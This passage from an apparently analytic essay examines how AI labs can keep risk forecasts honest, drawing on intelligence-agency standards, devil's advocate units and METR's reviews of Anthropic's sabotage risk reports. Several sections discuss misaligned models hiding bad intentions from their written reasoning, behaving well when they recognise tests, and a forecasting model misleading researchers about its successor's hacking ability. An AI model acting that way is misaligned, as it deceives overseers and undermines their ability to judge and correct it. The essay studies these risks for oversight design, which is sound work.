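The case is much weaker evidence that the merger helped. The staff had worked under the old structure until July, and OpenAI had written the Critical threshold long before then. Nobody knows whether a separate unit would have reached the same conclusion sooner, later or at all. The finding also came from tests of an existing model, so it doesn't show how OpenAI's leaders respond to a warning that comes months ahead.

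The evidence about Astra was also unusually easy to believe. By 1 September, OpenAI could report that the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor on that test too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In tests led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this evidence it had on 7 August, but a research leader would have struggled to explain away such results.

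Ignoring signs that the next model was a better hacker could also have been disastrous if those signs had leaked so soon after the break-in. The slowdown was short, too, and only 25 days after the finding OpenAI was promising to release Astra "soon". A forecast of a 35% risk, reported three months before an announced launch with no recent accident or spectacular test result, would be much harder for the new structure to handle.

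### Why it helps to agree on a threshold in advance

OpenAI's framework had largely settled before August how development should change if a model reached Critical ability, so staff could concentrate on whether Astra was dangerous enough to require that response. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards, as the framework required.

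The same approach can work with a probability. Suppose isolating a training run costs $30 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if the model turns out to be dangerous. Isolation is worth paying for when:

probability × $100 million > $30 million

The company should therefore act whenever the forecast is above 30%. At 50%, the expected loss is $50 million, well above the cost. But a leader who wants to keep the run going could accept the 50% forecast and still decide against isolation by arguing that the loss would be only $55 million. The expected loss would then be $27.5 million, and isolation would no longer look worthwhile.

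Agreeing on the 30% trigger a year earlier makes this harder. Leaders would have set it before they knew whose project it would delay, and anyone who wanted to change it later would have to do so openly. The official who saw little use in distinguishing 20% from 40% was probably right about many foreign policy debates, but with a trigger at 30%, that difference determines whether the run stops.

OpenAI's framework calls for early work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but it doesn't specify what probability counts as likely. The word can cause the same confusion as "serious possibility". A forecaster who puts the probability at 45% may think the work should begin, while a research leader thinks it can wait until the figure passes 60%.

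"Cannot rule out" is also vague, but it makes action easier to start because the people who want to continue have to show that the model is below the threshold, and uncertainty counts in favour of precautions. OpenAI's new monitoring system applies the same principle on a much shorter timescale, and nobody has to persuade an executive that the danger is real before an activity is paused. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. According to OpenAI, they are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

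A trigger this sensitive will sometimes stop harmless work. It may also become less useful as models improve, because a company that can't rule out Critical ability in any of its new models will learn little from another such finding. A fixed trigger can also tempt staff to keep estimates just below it, as the deficit limit tempted eurozone governments.

The company can also change the threshold. Eleven days after it announced the Astra finding, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment and "to better reflect the capabilities of future models". The revision could make the rules stricter, but the leaders whose projects the old threshold had just delayed would have a say in the new one.

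## Safeguards that try to keep both closeness and independence

A company that keeps its forecasters close to research can still protect their judgement by giving them written rules, appointing someone to argue against them, asking another team to review their work, or commissioning two separate forecasts. Intelligence agencies have used rules and official critics for decades, and Anthropic began trying out reviewers in 2025.

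### Written standards and someone to complain to

American intelligence analysts have worked under Intelligence Community Directive 203 since 2007. Congress had called for better analytic methods in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available information, and to follow nine rules of method.

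Some of these rules would suit an AI company well. Analysts must explain any change from an earlier judgement, so a team that lowered its forecast from 50% to 20% would have to explain why. Analysts must also consider plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event could have serious consequences, and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

The directive assigns a numerical range to each probability phrase. "Very unlikely" means 5–20%, and "unlikely" means 20–45%. On that scale, Anthropic's statement in August 2026 that severe, hidden misalignment was "very unlikely" would imply at least a 5% chance, which would be alarming. Anthropic presumably meant something much lower. The lowest phrase on the scale covers 1–5%, so an AI company would need extra terms for catastrophes with a probability below 1%. It would also need exact numbers near any threshold for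 action. If the company must act at 30%, "unlikely" could describe a forecast above or below that threshold.

Analysts who think someone has distorted their work can go to an ombudsman. *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* (Zulauf, 2021) explains that the 2004 law requires the Director of National Intelligence to appoint someone who can advise analysts about politicization and start inquiries. Under the directive, this person holds no other post in the director's office and keeps complaints confidential, except in cases such as serious misconduct. But the ombudsman reports to one of the director's deputies, and analysts at other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures before asking the ombudsman for help.

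If an AI company adopted written standards for forecasts, a forecaster whose manager demanded a lower risk estimate could report a breach of those standards, and an ombudsman could investigate it.

### The ombudsman's report on the 2020 election

In January 2021, the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, reported to the Senate Intelligence Committee on how agencies had assessed foreign threats to the 2020 election. The report, ODNI (2021), concluded that "there was politicization from above and below".

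The pressure from above mostly concerned Russia. Analysts said managers were slow to pass on their work because it was not well received. Richard Grenell, then acting Director of National Intelligence, held up one memorandum for weeks, and Zulauf said edits to it appeared politically motivated. Zulauf found no one who admitted writing a set of talking points that misrepresented the agencies' views. He did not interview Grenell, who had left office.

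Analysts of China seemed to slant their work in the other direction. Zulauf found that they hesitated to call Chinese actions interference because they disagreed with the administration's policies and did not want to support them. A forecaster at an AI company who opposes a launch might similarly avoid reporting evidence that the model is safe.

Part of the trouble began because a 2017 document defined "influence" and "interference" for analysts of Russia, but analysts of China had no equivalent. Policymakers noticed that the two groups described similar activities differently and asked hard questions. Leaders then edited the work to make it more consistent, often without explaining why, and analysts suspected political motives. Cyber and biology forecasters could cause a similar dispute if they meant different things by "severe harm".

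Zulauf had the usual reviewers check the published 2020 assessments against the directive's standards. They found no evidence of politicization, but he found some in emails, interviews and the history of the drafts. An auditor who reads only an AI company's final forecasts could likewise miss pressure on the forecasters, so the company would need to keep the drafts.

The rules did help a minority view reach readers. In October 2020, two senior officers wrote a memorandum with an alternative view of China's activities, and the National Intelligence Council published it despite resistance from CIA managers. ODNI's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), the agencies' final assessment, also records the dissent of the national intelligence officer for cyber, who thought China had taken some steps to undermine Trump's re-election. The Iraq estimate had similarly recorded the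 State Department's dissent.

The standards offer less protection against a determined director. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, which the director reapproved in June 2023, sets no penalty for breaking them. Two years later, Tulsi Gabbard was still able to fire the council's leaders after the dispute over Venezuela.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

A right to dissent is of little use if nobody disagrees. After Israeli military intelligence failed to anticipate the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973, it created a unit, Ipcha Mistabra, whose job is to challenge the assessments of the main research division.

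The devil's advocate has sometimes been right. In 2006, a Hezbollah missile hit an Israeli ship off Lebanon and killed four people. The crew had not switched on the ship's missile defences because naval intelligence believed Hezbollah had no such weapon. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs, the devil's advocate had argued that reports showed Hezbollah did.

The unit's head also warned about Hamas before the attack of 7 October 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* cites a Channel 12 report of four warnings. The officer sent notes to military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual assessment session on the 26th, and repeated the argument in front of the head of military intelligence the next day. He predicted that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi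 Arabia were moving towards normal relations.

This account comes from a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack, when he had an obvious reason to emphasise his warnings. But he gave dates and recipients that an inquiry could check. His argument, as reported, was about Hamas's motives and did not predict an invasion on a particular day. People closer to the raw intelligence had more specific evidence. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email in which a sergeant in signals intelligence warned that Hamas's plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A senior officer replied, "It sounds imaginary to me."

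The unit may have had too little standing to change anyone's mind. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, writes that the army had reduced the number of officers in the unit and lowered its commander's rank, and that the unit had lost its relevance by October 2023. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a book about the unit, adds that constant criticism damages relations with the research division, which can leave the critics out of discussions, and that a small unit can't read everything the division reads. According to the book, the unit was most effective when the head of military intelligence trusted its leader. A devil's advocate at an AI company would similarly depend on the trust of the executive it most needed to contradict.

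American agencies considered a similar post after 1973 but apparently did not act on the proposal at the time. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, recounts that CIA director William Colby wanted an automatic challenge to consensus. His staff interviewed senior managers, who objected that a person playing a role takes increasingly extreme positions and that policymakers wouldn't know what to do with the result. The staff observed in their study that managers most readily accepted the options least likely to have any real effect. The Defense Intelligence Agency created a devil's advocate post after the September 11 attacks.

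The managers had a point about role-playing. If a devil's advocate warns about every model, dangerous or safe, the warning itself is no evidence of danger, and a research leader with a prior estimate of 20% should change it only in response to the advocate's arguments. Some of the managers suggested using the method only where a mistaken majority view would have serious consequences. An AI company could appoint a challenger when a forecast is just below a trigger, and require research leaders to answer the challenge in writing before the run starts.

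### Second readers at Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic asked its Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR to criticise a report on sabotage risk, then published their reviews. Sabotage here means actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. The reviewers had no power to delay anything because, according to Anthropic (2025), Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold at which the company's safety policy would depend on the report.

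Both groups agreed with the overall conclusion but doubted some of the arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected most to Anthropic's confidence that Opus 4 would reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning. METR thought a model might act on such intentions almost by instinct, without writing them down. It also thought Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule out the possibility that the model behaved well because it recognised it was being tested.

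METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which would have made that reasoning easier to trust. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems, and the final version listed three. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism and chose to publish before everyone agreed.

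However, METR managed to interview only one employee and could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the effective computing power that went into its models. The official review also took about ten weeks, and the models were already in use. A review of that length would take up more than three-quarters of the period covered by a 90-day forecast.

The practice continued in March 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but again worried that the model might recognise tests. Anthropic's internal team also prepared a review. According to METR's full review (2026), Anthropic shared a draft of this internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. In a later report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said it had given the unredacted text to the internal team and would give it to some outside reviewers.

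In its May review of the risk from automated research, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Anthropic planned corrections, and in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR still thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

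METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion of the February report under review if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. It accepted the conclusion partly because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a major field of research since its release. In March, weeks of uneventful public use had also made METR more confident. That is reasonable evidence about an existing model, but it isn't available to someone forecasting the risks of a future one.

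The repeated worry about tests shows another weakness of review, since a company can publish a reviewer's objection twice without resolving it. Anthropic did act on some of what it learned from the pilot by changing training to make models' written reasoning more reliable.

### Averaging two forecasts

A company could also ask an embedded team and an independent unit for separate forecasts and average them. In the earlier hypothetical, the embedded team understated risk by 10 percentage points and had a standard deviation of 10, while the independent unit had no bias and a standard deviation of 15, giving mean squared errors of 200 and 225.

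Averaging halves the embedded team's bias, to 5 points. It also halves each team's random error, so it divides each variance by four. If the random errors are unrelated, the calculation is:

variance = (10² + 15²) ÷ 4 = 81.25

mean squared error = 5² + 81.25 = 106.25

The teams will probably share some random errors, because they look at the same test results. With a correlation of 0.5, the calculation becomes:

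variance = (10² + 15² + 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 15) ÷ 4 = 118.75

mean squared error = 5² + 118.75 = 143.75

The average is still much more accurate than either forecast alone. It can even improve if the independent unit exaggerates, because the biases would cancel out if that unit overstated risk by 10 points.

The gain disappears if the independent unit adopts the researchers' optimism. If both teams understate risk by 10 points and their random errors have a correlation of 0.5, the averaged forecast has a mean squared error of 10² + 118.75 = 218.75, above the embedded team's 200. Leaders can also lose the gain by using whichever forecast is lower. With unrelated errors and the original biases, that choice would understate risk by about 13 points on average and raise the mean squared error to about 269, higher than either team's.

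Squared error doesn't determine how the company should act on two forecasts. As in the earlier example, the company tightens security when a forecast reaches 30%. The table assumes that the forecasts' errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve.

| Rule | Missed warnings when the true probability is 40% | False alarms when it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Use the embedded forecast | 50% | 2% |
| Use the independent forecast | 25% | 25% |
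| Use the average | 29% | 5% |
| Act if either forecast reaches 30% | 13% | 27% |

The average misses slightly more warnings than the independent unit but raises far fewer false alarms. A company that fears missed warnings much more than delays should act if either forecast reaches the trigger. Whichever rule it uses, the board should see both forecasts.

### Sealed and scored forecasts

Two forecasts will stay separate only if the teams make them before discussing the question with each other. Each team could write down its probability and reasons and give them to someone who reports to the board, such as the company secretary. That person would reveal both forecasts at a meeting before the training run. The teams could then argue and revise their numbers, but the company would keep the originals. After 90 days, someone outside research would decide whether the model had crossed the threshold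 and calculate the Brier scores.

Over time, the record would show whether talking to research leaders improved the forecasts or only lowered them. Repeated requests for new drafts would also be less effective, because the first forecast would already be on file.

A company could publish a hash of a secret forecast, a short code computed from the document, to prove later that it had not altered the forecast. When the company released the document, anyone could check that it produced the same code. The document would have to include some random text, or outsiders could work out the forecast early by trying every percentage until the code matched.

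Because there are so few major models to forecast, the teams would also need to seal forecasts on smaller questions. METR made a similar recommendation after the 2025 pilot, asking Anthropic for "more proactive predictions" about model performance so that surprises would stand out. A good record of predicting test scores would still be only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting a catastrophe. The company would also have to define the event and set the date for opening the forecasts in advance, since leaders might otherwise postpone an embarrassing result or argue that it didn't count.

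### Rotation and dual reporting

Rotation could keep an independent unit's knowledge up to date. Researchers would join the unit for a year or two and then return to research, so the unit would always have members who had recently worked on a training run.

Officers on loan can face pressure from their home agency because they have to go back to it. Some of the officers who supported the 2020 memorandum on China were on loan from the CIA. Zulauf found that CIA managers pressed them to withdraw their support, and he noted that they would eventually have to return to the agency. Having a home agency did later protect many council officers.

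An AI company could prevent research leaders from deciding forecasters' pay or promotion for a few years after they return to research. It could instead make the move to forecasting permanent, although a researcher who left three years ago may know little about current training methods. Zulauf recommended a safer kind of rotation, in which analysts of Russia and China would spend time in each other's teams and learn to use terms the same way. Cyber and biology forecasters could do this without working for the leaders whose projects they assess.

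Under dual reporting, each forecaster would have two managers. A research leader would direct the daily work and provide access to training plans, while a chief risk officer would approve the forecasts and set the forecaster's pay. This resembles the arrangement at the CIA's mission centers, where the directorates kept control of professional standards.

Having a forecaster report to both a research leader and a risk officer works only if the officer can judge the forecaster's work independently. If the officer asks the research leader for a performance review, the research leader regains most of the control. Scored forecasts would help, because they provide evidence that doesn't come from the research leader. A forecaster with two managers can also face pressure from both. In 2020, the Director of National Intelligence wanted more emphasis on China, while CIA managers tried to suppress the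 alternative view. When managers at an AI company disagree about a forecast, the board should receive the forecaster's original number with both managers' comments.

### AI systems as a second opinion

AI systems came close to human professionals in forecasting contests in 2026, so a second forecast no longer requires a second team. A company could ask such a system hundreds of small questions about every checkpoint of a model in training, at little cost and without waiting for a written report. Unlike employees, the system would have no shares or promotion prospects that could bias its forecasts.

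Contest questions are mostly about public events, so good results don't show how well an AI system would forecast from private training records. The system would also need access to those records. If it were given only what research leaders chose to share, it would have the same problem as an independent unit that waits for them to answer its requests.

The company's own model is a doubtful source of independent advice. The company trained it, and staff choose its instructions and evidence, so its forecasts may reflect their assumptions. Running it many times does little to remove this problem. If one run has a standard deviation of 15 points and any two runs have a correlation of 0.9, the average of a thousand runs still has a standard deviation of about 14 points.

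A misaligned model might also have reasons to mislead. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that a model would gain little by hiding its capabilities. METR disagreed because a misaligned model might benefit from misleading researchers about longer-term trends while it waited for a better chance to cause damage. METR did not report that Opus 4 had done this. A model that forecasts its successor's hacking ability would have a good opportunity to mislead researchers this way.

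A competitor's model would be more independent, although models trained on much of the same text will share some errors. To use one, the company would have to send its training plans to a rival or run a publicly available open-weight model on its own computers. It could also let an outside assessor choose the model, write the questions and keep the answers. The forecasts would still cost little to produce, but the assessor would need enough access to the company's records to know whether the model had received the right evidence.
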